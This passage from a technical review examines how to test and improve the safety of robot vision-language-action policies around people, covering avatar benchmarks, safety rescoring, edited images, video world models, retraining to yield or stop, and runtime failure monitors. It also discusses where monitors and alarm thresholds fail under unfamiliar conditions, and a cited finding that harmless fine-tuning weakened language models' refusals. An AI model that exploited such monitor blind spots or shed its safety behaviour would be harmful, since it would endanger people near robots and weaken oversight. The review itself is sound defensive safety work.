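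ACT's lower collision rate doesn't show that it is better at avoiding people, because it succeeded about half as often as π0 and may have spent less time reaching into the shared space. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that inactivity made policies look safer in simulated household tasks. Policies without fine-tuning appeared safe in 78 to 83 percent of trials, but they broke a safety rule in 30 to 54 percent of the trials in which they did anything with the task's objects. Fine-tuning π0.5 on safe demonstrations raised the share of trials in which it engaged with the objects from 41 to 84 percent, and lowered violations within those trials from 54 to 21 percent. The collision rates for the avatars aren't corrected for inactivity, so they don't separate it from skill at avoiding people.

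The results by group show which tasks really test a robot's response to a person.

| Task group | Script without information about the avatar | π0 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 38% | 16% | 11% |
| Contribution | 54% | 16% | 4% |
| Interruption | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Co-presence | 97% | 31% | 18% |

A program with no information about the avatar's position finished 97 percent of co-presence episodes without touching it. The avatar evidently gets in the way too rarely for a high score to show that a policy yields, even though co-presence sounds most like the situation of a bystander in a factory. Interruption tasks are closer to the conflict events that need testing at a site, and π0 and ACT each succeeded in only 9 percent of them.

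Failed manipulation, or failure to recover after the avatar changed something, accounted for 60 to 66 percent of the learned policies' failures, and collisions for 22 to 27 percent. ACT's overall success and collision rates imply a collision share of about 11 percent, so the collision range may not apply to all four policies. In the task of taking a kitchen knife from the avatar's hand, no policy succeeded in any of 100 episodes.

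The avatars come in 46 appearances, but the researchers don't break down the results by appearance, so the benchmark provides no evidence about clothing or build. If each avatar appeared equally often, every policy has already been tested in about 80 episodes with each one. Anyone who reruns the published code could log which avatar was present and check whether the robot hits some more often than others. Each avatar would need to appear in the same mix of tasks, because otherwise the effect of a difficult task could be mistaken for the effect of an avatar's appearance.

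#### Training with avatars, and a check on a real arm

The researchers also tested whether demonstrations with an avatar help by training ACT separately for each of 25 tasks, once on demonstrations without an avatar and once on the same number with one. Average success with an avatar present rose from 10 to 15 percent, and success without one stayed about the same (42 and 41 percent). The gain was 8 points in Contribution tasks, 5 in Co-presence and 3 in Interruption. Collisions count as failures, but the comparison has no separate collision rate, so some or all of the gain could come from better grasping rather than fewer collisions.

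They then tried ACT on a real xArm robot, which had to put objects in a bin. All of ACT's training data came from the simulator, and each setting had 30 trials. After training without avatars, the robot succeeded in 12 trials when working alone, 4 when a person threw in one of the objects, and none when a person picked up the object it was about to grasp. After training with avatars, it succeeded in 10 trials when a person threw in an object, but still in none when a person picked up its target. By the formula in the previous section, the improvement from 4 to 10 has a *z* of 1.83, which is promising but short of the usual threshold.

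The real-robot study left out Co-presence because the set-up couldn't measure the distance between the person and the robot precisely. The study therefore doesn't check the simulated collision rates, which somebody approving a robot would most want to rely on. It does provide some support for using the simulated demonstrations in training.

### Successful runs that break a safety rule

Many popular benchmarks only check whether the robot reached its goal. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored the runs of 24 policies on two of them, LIBERO and the kitchen simulator RoboCasa-365, for safety without changing the tasks. Its eight rules limit things like contact force (200 newtons), the movement of other objects (5 millimetres) and the tilt of an object in the gripper (15 degrees). A rule applies only where the task allows the robot to follow it, so the tilt limit doesn't apply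 when the robot puts a bottle into a wine rack.

On LIBERO, 15 policies had average success rates above 90 percent, and each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of its runs. In the kitchen tasks, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of its successful runs. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate on these tasks, 81.9 percent, but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

Many of these violations would not injure anyone. Pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres is enough to break a rule, and in one kitchen task every successful run by every policy was a violation, which points to a problem with the task or the rule. Fan and colleagues therefore also score how severe each violation is. For a contact force of *F* newtons above the limit of 200, the score is

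min( 1, (*F* − 200) / 200 )

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 for severity, one of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and one of 400 newtons or more scores 1. Each run gets the score of its worst violation. π0 had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchen, largely because it succeeded in only 32 percent of its runs. When failed runs are included, it broke a rule about 56 percent of the time, and its average severity was the highest of the nine policies.

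The force results are the most relevant to people, even though no people appear in the scenes. Forces typically exceeded the limit for one control step on LIBERO and four in the kitchen, at most about 200 milliseconds. A supervisor who needs half a second to press an emergency stop can't prevent a blow that short. The exact forces are less trustworthy, because the simulator calculates contact once per step and smooths out brief peaks. In a small trial on a real SO-101 arm, covering two of the eight kinds of rule, Fan and colleagues judged 4 of 26 successful runs unsafe from video. This suggests that unsafe successes also occur outside the simulator, but 26 runs are too few for a useful estimate of how often.

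The same scoring could include people if the simulator recorded the distance between the robot and each part of a person's body. The team would have to write rules based on those distances, such as a speed limit near the head. The team should also let the simulation run on after the robot reaches its goal. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continues for five seconds after success to detect objects that roll, tip or fall. A bottle that falls off a shelf could land on someone kneeling below.

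Researchers can also use safety scores to train models. Fan and colleagues paired successful runs that started from the same position, one safe and one unsafe, then trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

### Editing a person into a camera image

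All these simulators can show only the bodies and objects that somebody has modelled in 3D. An image-editing model can instead add a kneeling worker in a hooded coverall to a real picture from the robot's camera. This lets a team do red teaming, a deliberate search for conditions in which a system fails, with outfits that the team doesn't own.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) developed a method that predicts a policy's success rate from edited camera images. An image-editing model makes one change to images from the start of ordinary trials, such as adding a person close to the table. It produces four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.

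The policy's network turns each edited image into a list of numbers, as it would during normal operation. The researchers measure how far this list φ(*o*) lies from the lists for ordinary images φ(*o*ᵢ):

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of φ(*o*) and φ(*o*ᵢ)

They average this over the closest few ordinary images and flag an edited image as an anomaly if the result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags equals the robot's usual failure rate. The predicted success rate under the new condition is then

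1 − (share of edited images flagged)

Suppose a robot normally succeeds 65 percent of the time, so the threshold is set to flag 35 percent of ordinary images. If the threshold then flags 60 of 100 images with an added worker in a coverall, the predicted success rate beside such a worker is 40 percent.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, with two diffusion policies and 12 changed conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success far more than having a person stand closer than in the training data. In the real trials, the new table height cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 percent, while having the person closer left it roughly unchanged.

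That last result suggests the robot will complete its task, but not necessarily that the person will be safe. The method predicts task success, and a robot that ignores people can succeed until one of them is in the way. If adding a person barely changes the network's numbers, the method predicts normal performance. For a policy that never trained with people, the same finding could mean that the person will have no effect on the robot's motion.

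Edited images are more useful for safety if the team compares the policy's commands with and without the added person, as in the matched-image test described earlier. The policy has failed if adding a person whose arm lies across the robot's path doesn't change the commands.

The edited images may be wrong. Majumdar and colleagues edited each camera's picture separately, so a person added this way may stand in slightly different places in the overhead and wrist views. A team can check for such errors as it checks a mannequin against an employee, by comparing the policy's commands for real and edited pictures of the same outfit. If the commands match for several outfits, the team can place more trust in edited images of other outfits.

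### Generating what happens next

A video world model predicts the camera images that would follow from a robot's movements. Testers can use it to estimate whether the robot would hit a person a second later, which a still image can't show. The policy receives a generated image and outputs an action chunk, the world model generates the images that would result, and the loop repeats without a real robot.

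In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) at Google DeepMind built such a system by further training the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The system generates eight-second episodes from four camera views at once, and people judge whether the robot succeeded. To create a new situation, the researchers edit the overhead image, and a second version of Veo generates matching views for the other cameras.

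The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a VLA policy. In ordinary scenes, the system ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. To check the predictions for edited scenes, the researchers made the same changes on a real table: a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy and a new object to pick up. For the strongest version of the policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, and the system correctly predicted that the new object would lower the success rate most.

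The researchers also used the system to look for dangerous behavior in scenes with hazards, and reproduced some of it on the real robot. Their scenarios could include a person. But they measured agreement using cloths, toys and other objects, so using the system to predict the effect of an unfamiliar coverall or a crouching body is an extrapolation.

Some later systems have much higher correlations. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report a correlation of 0.989 between their system's scores and real-robot evaluations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 real sessions.

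These correlations don't show whether the predicted success rates are accurate. As the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, a high correlation means that policies with higher real success rates also get higher predicted ones. A system that predicted half the true rate for every policy would still have a perfect correlation of 1. A high correlation is fine for choosing between two policies, but someone deciding whether a robot may work near people needs to know how often it will hit them.

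In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model predicted the results of actions that each policy had already chosen, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy would respond to generated images. Testing a policy's behavior around an unfamiliar person requires giving it images of that person and letting it choose its own actions.

Generated video can also hide a robot's failures, which is dangerous in safety testing. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes video models that show a completed task after the robot's grasp has failed. Its improved model cut the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator, not a real robot. An error of 7 points is too large for checking a collision rate of 3 percent. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), one world model kept predicting high success after the researchers moved a basket, although success in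 the reference environment fell sharply.

A model that turns a missed grasp into a successful one might also turn a collision into a near miss, or generate a worker who leans out of the way. This is speculation, but the agreement figures above all measure task success, so they can't rule it out. *StressDream* (2026) instead steers the video toward a failure described in words. A tester could perhaps ask for a worker who stands up underneath the arm. The resulting video might reveal a danger that ordinary generation misses, but it wouldn't show how often that danger would occur.

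The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the video. Retraining a robot to yield changes the behavior that the world model has to predict, so the supplier should check the model again with real trials.

### Which results to confirm on hardware

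The methods have different gaps, so agreement between them is more useful than a high score on one.

| Method | Body | Clothing | Contact | Human reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hands | Hand only, in varied postures | None | Calculated by a physics simulator | None; the hand is still or repeats a set path |
| Avatars | Whole moving body | 46 fixed appearances | Detected from distance; no measure of injury | Scripted, sometimes triggered by the gripper |
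| Safety scoring of existing tasks | None | None | Simulated force, with brief peaks smoothed | None |
| Edited images | Any pose the model can draw | Any outfit the model can draw | None | None |
| Generated video | Potentially any | Potentially any | Generated, and possibly wrong | Generated, with no measured accuracy |

Simulations reproduce human reactions least well. A scripted avatar doesn't flinch or step back, so it may get hit when a real person would have moved. It also doesn't lunge to catch a falling cup, so the simulation may miss a collision that a real person would have caused. A simulated collision rate could therefore be too high or too low, and correcting it requires trials with real people.

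Timing needs checking too. LIBERO-Safety acknowledges that its simulation can't fully capture hardware delays. If the simulator waits while the network computes, a robot that reacts half a second late in the factory will appear to react immediately in simulation. The team can measure the real delay and contact force with the padded arm on a pole.

Results can differ between simulation and a real robot even when no people are involved. Peng and colleagues also ran their safety tests on a physical Franka arm and found only partial agreement with the simulation. A simulated test without failures therefore doesn't justify skipping the stages with mannequins and slowed robots. Simulated failures may also be simulator errors, but they are easy to check with a mannequin and help the team decide what to examine first.

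A team could first test the 64 combinations of pose and outfit in the earlier test plan with edited images, comparing the policy's commands for each one. It could then test the combinations that look worst with moving avatars. Those that fail should go to the mannequin stage first. The team should also test a random sample of the passing combinations on hardware, because otherwise it won't find out what the simulation misses. If a sample of 20 all pass on hardware, up to 14 percent of the combinations that passed in simulation could still fail on the real robot, by the same formula that gave the upper limits on collision rates.

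## Training the policy to yield and to stop

Suppose the tests show that the can-sorting robot hits a kneeling worker in a hooded coverall in 6 of 20 trials. The developer can record new demonstrations with such a worker, change the actions that the policy copies from existing recordings, or train the policy in a simulator that penalises unsafe behaviour. Each of these fixes changes the network's weights, so it may also change how the robot moves around people it used to avoid.

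### Recording the missing response

The most direct fix is to have operators demonstrate the right response to a kneeling worker, usually pulling the arms back instead of pausing, as in HABIT. Simulated people may also help, although the gain in *HARP-Bench* was small.

The repair may need fewer demonstrations if the policy has already trained around people on other tasks. Song and colleagues trained π0.5 on up to 100 demonstrations from each of 41 HABIT tasks, then fine-tuned it on a task that wasn't among them. In Waste Sorting, 50 demonstrations with this earlier training worked as well as 200 without it. In Shelf Cleaning, 100 demonstrations with the earlier training gave a 60 percent success rate, while 200 without it gave at most 45 percent. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so the difference is 12 successes against at most 9, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. Much of the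 gain came from better grasping, so these results don't show that 50 demonstrations are enough to teach yielding.

Models trained on the same recordings can behave differently. After training on HABIT, π0.5 yielded in all 92 conflicts, while GR00T yielded in 89 percent of 47 conflicts in Waste Sorting and 95 percent of 63 in Box Packaging. Song and colleagues kept GR00T's visual encoder fixed during training, which may have limited what it could learn about people, though they didn't test this. If a robot still collides after training on good recordings, the developer can try updating more of the network or switching to another base model.

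### Stopping a task that is already under way

A person may arrive when the robot is already holding something. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* that even after a policy learns not to start a task, it may still finish the task if it takes over partway through.

The experiments used OpenVLA-OFT on simulated LIBERO tasks and treated some of them, such as turning on a stove, as prohibited. The original policy began each task, and a modified policy then took over, either ten control steps after the gripper first started to close (early) or halfway between that point and the end of the task (midway).

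One of the modified policies learned to return the arm to its home position. It never turned on the stove when it ran from the start, but it turned it on in 97.5 percent of runs when it took over early in the task and in every run when it took over midway. Its training examples interrupted the task before the gripper touched the stove, so they didn't cover later stages. With the same method applied to placing a wine bottle, the robot never completed the task after a midway takeover, but 65 percent of those runs involved a drop or similar incident.

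A policy that stops at the start never reaches the later stages, so a test from the start doesn't show how it would act in them. When the gripper is already around the bottle, the images closely match the original demonstrations, and the policy may still output the original actions.

Liu and colleagues' method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), therefore provides examples of stopping throughout the task. They first check that a simple program can hold the arm still from the takeover points without finishing the task or causing an incident. They then take the demonstrations of the prohibited task, keep the images and instruction, and replace the actions in each chunk:

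- The new arm commands request no movement.
- The new gripper command repeats the chunk's first gripper command, so a gripper that is holding a bottle normally stays closed.

"No movement" is usually not zero on the network's output scale. On that scale, −1 and 1 correspond to the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded motion, *q*₀₁ and *q*₉₉. The value for no movement in a given direction is

*h* = 2(0 − *q*₀₁) / (*q*₉₉ − *q*₀₁) − 1

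If the recorded motion ranges from −2 to 6 millimetres per step, *h* is −0.5. An output of zero would move the arm 2 millimetres at every step.

The policy then trains on these holding examples together with the original demonstrations of the tasks it should keep. Training minimises the sum of two average errors:

L = L(holding) + L(retained tasks)

Before this training, the policy finished the prohibited task after 99.7 percent of takeovers. SAFI reduced this to 1.3 percent, with no recorded drops or falls. The robot still succeeded in 93 to 97 percent of trials on permitted tasks, compared with 94 to 99 percent before.

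Most of the improvement came from examples from the later stages. When Liu and colleagues took all the holding examples from before the gripper closed, the policy finished the prohibited task after 100 percent of takeovers in one group of tasks and 98.7 percent in another. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole demonstration reduced both figures to 0.6 percent.

Nearly all the completions counted in the 1.3 percent average came from midway takeovers in one task, with a bowl between a plate and a small dish, where the robot finished 27.5 percent of the time. Doubling the observation period to 440 steps, or about 22 seconds, raised this to about 38 percent and lowered the share of runs in which the gripper still touched the bowl at the end from 72.5 to 32.5 percent. A learned hold can evidently drift, which matters if someone stays under the arm for several minutes.

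### From prohibited tasks to people

SAFI was tested in simulation on prohibited tasks, with one VLA model and no people present. In the main tests, the instruction also identifies the task as prohibited. A robot sorting cans beside a kneeling worker is following a permitted instruction and must stop because of what is in the image.

A second experiment comes closer to this. Placing a particular box in the scene triggered the policy to move the box to a chosen part of the table. The harmful and harmless demonstrations could have the same instruction, so the policy had to use the image to tell them apart. SAFI reduced completion of this harmful action from 87.5 percent to zero, and the robot still succeeded in 96 percent of ordinary trials without the box. A VLA policy can therefore learn to hold still because of something it sees. However, the experiment used a specific box that appeared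 in training, which an unfamiliar worker by definition did not.

A developer could apply the method to recordings in which someone enters the robot's path, replacing the recorded actions with commands to hold still. This would take little effort, but holding still is the wrong response if the arm is in the person's way, and a two-legged robot may fall if it freezes. Liu and colleagues suggest putting an object down or withdrawing from contact as responses to explore in future work. Teaching a robot to retreat would require demonstrations from operators or paths from a motion planner.

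Whichever response the developer chooses, the training examples and the test should cover every stage of the task. In the test, a dummy arm should enter while the gripper is open, while it is closing, and while it is carrying something.

### Penalising unsafe behavior

Reinforcement learning lets a policy try actions in a simulator and makes those that score well more likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, use two scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for unsafe behavior. Training looks for network weights θ that

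maximise *J*ᵣ(θ) subject to *J*꜀(θ) ≤ *b*

Here *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward per episode, *J*꜀ is the expected total cost, and *b* is the cost limit. Later steps count slightly less in both totals. Each step with a safety violation typically adds 1 to the cost.

A Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. Training adjusts θ to make the following expression small and λ to make it large:

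−*J*ᵣ(θ) + λ(*J*꜀(θ) − *b*)

λ rises when the cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for violations, and falls toward zero when the cost is below the limit, so that training concentrates on the task. Suppose a shortcut past a fragile vase adds 1 to the reward and 3 to the cost. The shortcut is worth taking when λ is 0.2, because 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, but not when λ is 0.5, because 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5.

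Zhang and colleagues trained a mobile robot to find and pick up objects in simulated houses. They compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains for task success alone, and then changed the colours in the scenes. The table gives the success rate and average cost.

| Task | FLaRe | SafeVLA | SafeVLA with changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 80.4%, cost 3.1 |
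| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 90.2%, cost 1.8 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 | 60.2%, cost 15.3 |

SafeVLA reduced the combined cost by about 84 percent without lowering success. It also did better than a version of FLaRe that subtracted safety costs directly from the reward.

Changing colours, the test most relevant to unfamiliar clothing, lowered success by only 3 to 6 percentage points but raised the safety cost to between 1.7 and 4.9 times its normal level. Some of this increase may be chance, because the safety cost in the task of picking up an object hardly changed when colours, lighting and materials all changed together. Still, a developer who checks only task success in new conditions could miss a large increase in violations.

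The five hazards in the training scenes were tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects crowded together, objects that could easily fall, and dangerous equipment; none was a person. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same method in simplified rooms without these hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. A policy would likewise learn little from a penalty for hitting people if the simulator contained no people, or only standing ones.

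### Why an average can miss the rare person

A limit on average cost allows a policy to do very badly with a small group. Let *p* be the share of episodes with a worker lying under equipment, *C*₁ the average cost in those episodes and *C*₀ the average cost in all others. Leaving aside the reduced weight of later steps, the overall cost is

*J*꜀ = *p* *C*₁ + (1 − *p*)*C*₀

Suppose the constraint counts collisions, an episode ends at the first collision, and the limit is one collision per 100 episodes. If a worker lies under equipment in one of every 500 episodes, hitting that worker every time adds only 0.002 to the average number of collisions per episode. The policy still meets the limit of 0.01 as long as other collisions average less than about 0.008 per episode. Once the average is below the limit, λ falls, and training may no longer push the policy to avoid the worker if doing so would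 slow the task.

A limit of *b* on the collision rate across all episodes allows a rate of up to *b*/*p* within a group that appears in a fraction *p* of them. With *b* = 0.01, this is 2 percent for people who appear in half the episodes, 10 percent for people who appear in a tenth, and 100 percent for people who appear in 1 percent or fewer.

SafeVLA reduced the most severe failures in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that it eliminated runs with a cost above 10, and that its worst run was about one thirty-fifth as severe as FLaRe's. But some runs must have exceeded 10 in the fetching task with changed colours, where the average cost was 15.3.

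A better approach for a mixed workforce is to give each group its own limit:

*J*꜀(θ, group *g*) ≤ *b*₍g₎ for every group *g*

The method already allows several limits, each with its own multiplier, so each group of people can have a separate limit. If the robot keeps hitting people who are lying down, only the multiplier for that group has to rise. The simulator must produce enough episodes with each group to estimate whether the robot is exceeding that group's limit. Someone also has to think of each group in advance, because a group missing from the simulator, such as people in mascot suits, has no multiplier to raise.

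### Varying how people look

Developers can also vary the people in the demonstrations. Song and colleagues suggest that the variety of operators and clothing colours in HABIT helped their policies with new people. They didn't train a comparison policy on one person in one outfit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A site could measure how variety in people and clothing affects yielding by recording two sets of episodes, one with a single person in work clothes and the other with ten people in different outfits. Both sets should have the same number of episodes and the same reaches. Testers would train the same model on each set, then compare how well the two resulting policies yield to people who appear in neither. Every outfit should appear with every kind of reach and in some recordings without a conflict. Otherwise the policy could learn to yield to a particular garment, such as an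 orange vest, instead of to a conflict.

Editing the images is another option, especially for loose clothing that is unsafe to wear near a remotely controlled arm. An image-editing model could put a hooded coverall on the person in an existing recording and leave the operator's actions unchanged, provided those actions would still be right. A different colour doesn't change where the arm should go, but a thick winter coat takes up more space, so the recorded retreat might leave too little room. Turning a standing worker into a kneeling one could make the recorded retreat wrong, so new poses generally need new demonstrations.

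The edits also have to match across cameras and over time. The 1.65 hours of Waste Sorting used for training contain about 178,000 images from the three robot-side cameras. If the coverall flickers or the editing model moves a hand, the policy may learn from the error. Also editing outfits in some recordings that contain no conflict would keep the policy from treating editing errors as a signal to retreat.

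Random changes to brightness, contrast and colour are much easier, and Song and colleagues used them to train GR00T. These changes may help the policy handle a new shirt, but they don't alter the person's outline.

### Whether later training erases yielding

A site that buys a policy trained around people may later fine-tune it on a new task with recordings made in an empty workspace. These recordings contain no examples of yielding, so the training error wouldn't show whether the policy had stopped yielding. Song and colleagues leave the effect of such fine-tuning on yielding to future work, and no published test appears to have measured it directly.

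Research on forgetting whole tasks gives mixed evidence. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when VLA models learned tasks one after another from real robot recordings. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that large pretrained models forget little if training includes a small amount of old data, a method called replay. Neither result shows whether a policy would still yield after learning new tasks, and it could stop yielding while still doing its old tasks well.

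In SAFI, a more extreme example, Liu and colleagues trained only on holding examples, without the permitted tasks, and success on those tasks fell to zero within 300 updates of eight examples each. This shows how quickly a policy can lose a skill, although recordings from an empty workspace teach a robot to ignore people less directly than holding examples teach it to stand still. Language models can also lose safety behavior during harmless training. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on maths problems substantially weakened two models' refusal of harmful requests.

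Mixing both kinds of recordings seems to be a good precaution. Song and colleagues trained π0.5 on HABIT and empty-workspace recordings together, with the same number of updates as for either set alone. On the two tasks they tested, the policy trained on both had the highest success rate, with and without a person present. This suggests that empty-workspace recordings do no harm if the policy also keeps training on recordings with people, though it doesn't show what happens when the empty-workspace training comes later.

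The site should also repeat the same conflicts before and after fine-tuning. If the yield rate drops from 100 to 95 percent, a test of 92 independent conflicts has a 99 percent chance of showing at least one failure to yield. If the rate drops only to 99 percent, that chance is about 60 percent.

### Checking the repair on other people

If the robot no longer hits the kneeling worker in any of 20 trials after new training, the developer still has to find out whether it learned to avoid kneeling people in general or only this worker in this coverall. Each test below changes something different. As before, the tests start with mannequins and padded props.

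| Test after the repair | What a collision would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same worker and coverall, new reach | The policy learned a particular movement |
| New person, same coverall and pose | The policy relies on the first worker's build or way of moving |
| Same worker and pose, new outfit | The policy relies on the coverall |
| New person, outfit and pose | The repair doesn't extend far beyond its training data |
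| People and outfits that passed earlier | The repair damaged behavior that used to work |

The final test must use people and outfits that did not influence any choice during the repair. Liu and colleagues used ten starting positions per task to choose among saved versions of the network, then tested the chosen version on forty others. A site needs to divide its volunteers in the same way. If the developer tries five versions on the same three volunteers and keeps the best, the result will look better than it should, even if none of the volunteers appears in the training data.

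When a new outfit causes a collision, the developer will probably add it to the training data, so the next round of testing needs a different outfit and preferably a different person. The useful measure is how often the robot fails on the first attempt with each new group. If that rate stays the same after several rounds, the repairs fix individual cases without making the robot safer around unfamiliar people.

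## Software that watches or corrects the policy

Even a well-trained robot will eventually meet a person, pose or outfit it wasn't trained for. Software outside the network can help on that first encounter, without retraining. A runtime monitor watches the policy and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, usually so the robot stops or a supervisor takes over. A safety filter changes any command that would bring the arm too close to something.

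A site's robot might not have software that watches or corrects its policy. Gupta (2026) points out in *How VLAs Fail Differently* that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the network's output to the motors without checking it against any limits, and that π0's code doesn't check its network's output either.

### Detecting failure from the policy's own features

*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor that uses numbers the policy has already computed. Each time the policy processes an image, the monitor takes the list of numbers in the network's last layer, just before the network converts them into motion. A much smaller network turns this list, *e*, into a failure score. In one version, the score at time *t* is a running total:

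*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + σ(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ))

Here *g* is the small network and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. The training data are recorded runs, each labelled as a success or a failure. Training raises the score throughout the failed runs and lowers it throughout the successful ones, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong.

The method relies on failures having similar features. When the researchers plotted the features of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

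Researchers usually rate such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over four simulated set-ups, the running-total version reached 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on tasks that the monitor had not trained on, where the best competing method reached 0.74. In tests on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, the monitor raised alarms after the policy froze or an object slipped out of the gripper. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each cycle of π0 or π0-FAST.

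In these experiments, "failure" means that the robot didn't complete its task. If the can-sorting robot bumps a kneeling worker and still sorts the cans, the run counts as a success, and training the monitor on it would lower the score for similar runs. Anyone who wants to use this monitor near people should label every run with contact or a near miss as a failure.

The monitor also depends on what the policy's features contain. If a person's presence barely changes them, as may happen with a policy trained in an empty workspace, the monitor has almost no information about the person. It gets new features only when the policy processes a new image, so it can't respond to a person's sudden reach any earlier than the policy can.

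*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) also shows that OpenVLA's internal activations can predict a failed task before the robot reaches a state it can't recover from.

### Learning from successes only

FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), learns from successful runs and measures how much the current situation differs from them. It therefore doesn't need failure data, which researchers could collect around people only by staging collisions or waiting for them.

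Of the nine ways compared for computing the score, the one that did best overall uses a flow model, a network trained to transform the policy's observations (image features and the robot's own state) into random noise. Familiar observations become noise of a typical size, while unfamiliar ones tend to become larger values. The score is the squared length of the resulting list of numbers, |*Z*|².

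The researchers tested FAIL-Detect in simulation and on a pair of Franka arms that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They report an average balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't. The reported averages use the score that worked best on each test, so a site that has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

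This approach looks well suited to unfamiliar people, since nobody has to predict which outfits will cause trouble. But it could raise a false alarm when the image is unfamiliar and there is no danger, such as when a visitor in a mascot suit stands quietly out of reach. It could also miss real danger. Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such scores might change little when someone kneels beside the robot, because that affects the images but not the gripper.

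### How conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold

Both monitors raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms.

In its simplest form, a team records 99 successful runs that it didn't use for training and notes the highest score in each. It sorts these 99 scores and makes the 95th lowest the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent. In general, for *n* runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score with rank

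(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the lowest. SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a version in which the threshold changes during the run. At each moment, it equals the average score of the successful runs at that point plus an allowance for normal variation.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. Suppose everyone in the 99 calibration runs wore ordinary work clothes, and then someone arrives in a hooded coverall. The new run's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If the coverall raises the score so much that half of all harmless runs with that person exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate for that person is 50 percent, even though the software is set to 5 percent.

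FAIL-Detect had a similar problem with changes much smaller than a new person. On the real robot, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white and grey towels from training with a green one. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, some versions of the monitor then flagged most of the successful runs. Some of these runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms weren't entirely unreasonable. Setting the threshold under the new conditions helped, but a 5 percent limit requires at least 19 successful runs under those conditions, and the robot has no runs with a person it has never encountered.

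Including a few people in coveralls in the calibration runs solves only part of the problem, because the 5 percent limit is an average over everyone. If coveralls appear in one run in 20, the monitor could flag every run with someone in coveralls and no others and still meet the limit. The limit on average collisions in training has the same weakness. Setting a separate threshold for each group solves both problems, but only for groups that somebody has thought of.

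A buyer should also ask whether a false-alarm rate applies to whole runs or to single time steps. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, somewhat as a person's body might, and successful episodes fell from 57 to 17 out of 100. Their monitor was very good at identifying the steps just before a failure, with an AUROC of 0.972, but its AUROC was only 0.689 when they shifted the image sideways instead. Both figures may be too high because the test episodes had the same starting positions as those used to fit the monitor.

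With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed in 43 of 100 normal episodes. But if steps were independent, a 5 percent false-alarm rate per step would cause a false alarm within the first 14 steps in about half of all runs.

### Monitoring the commands alone

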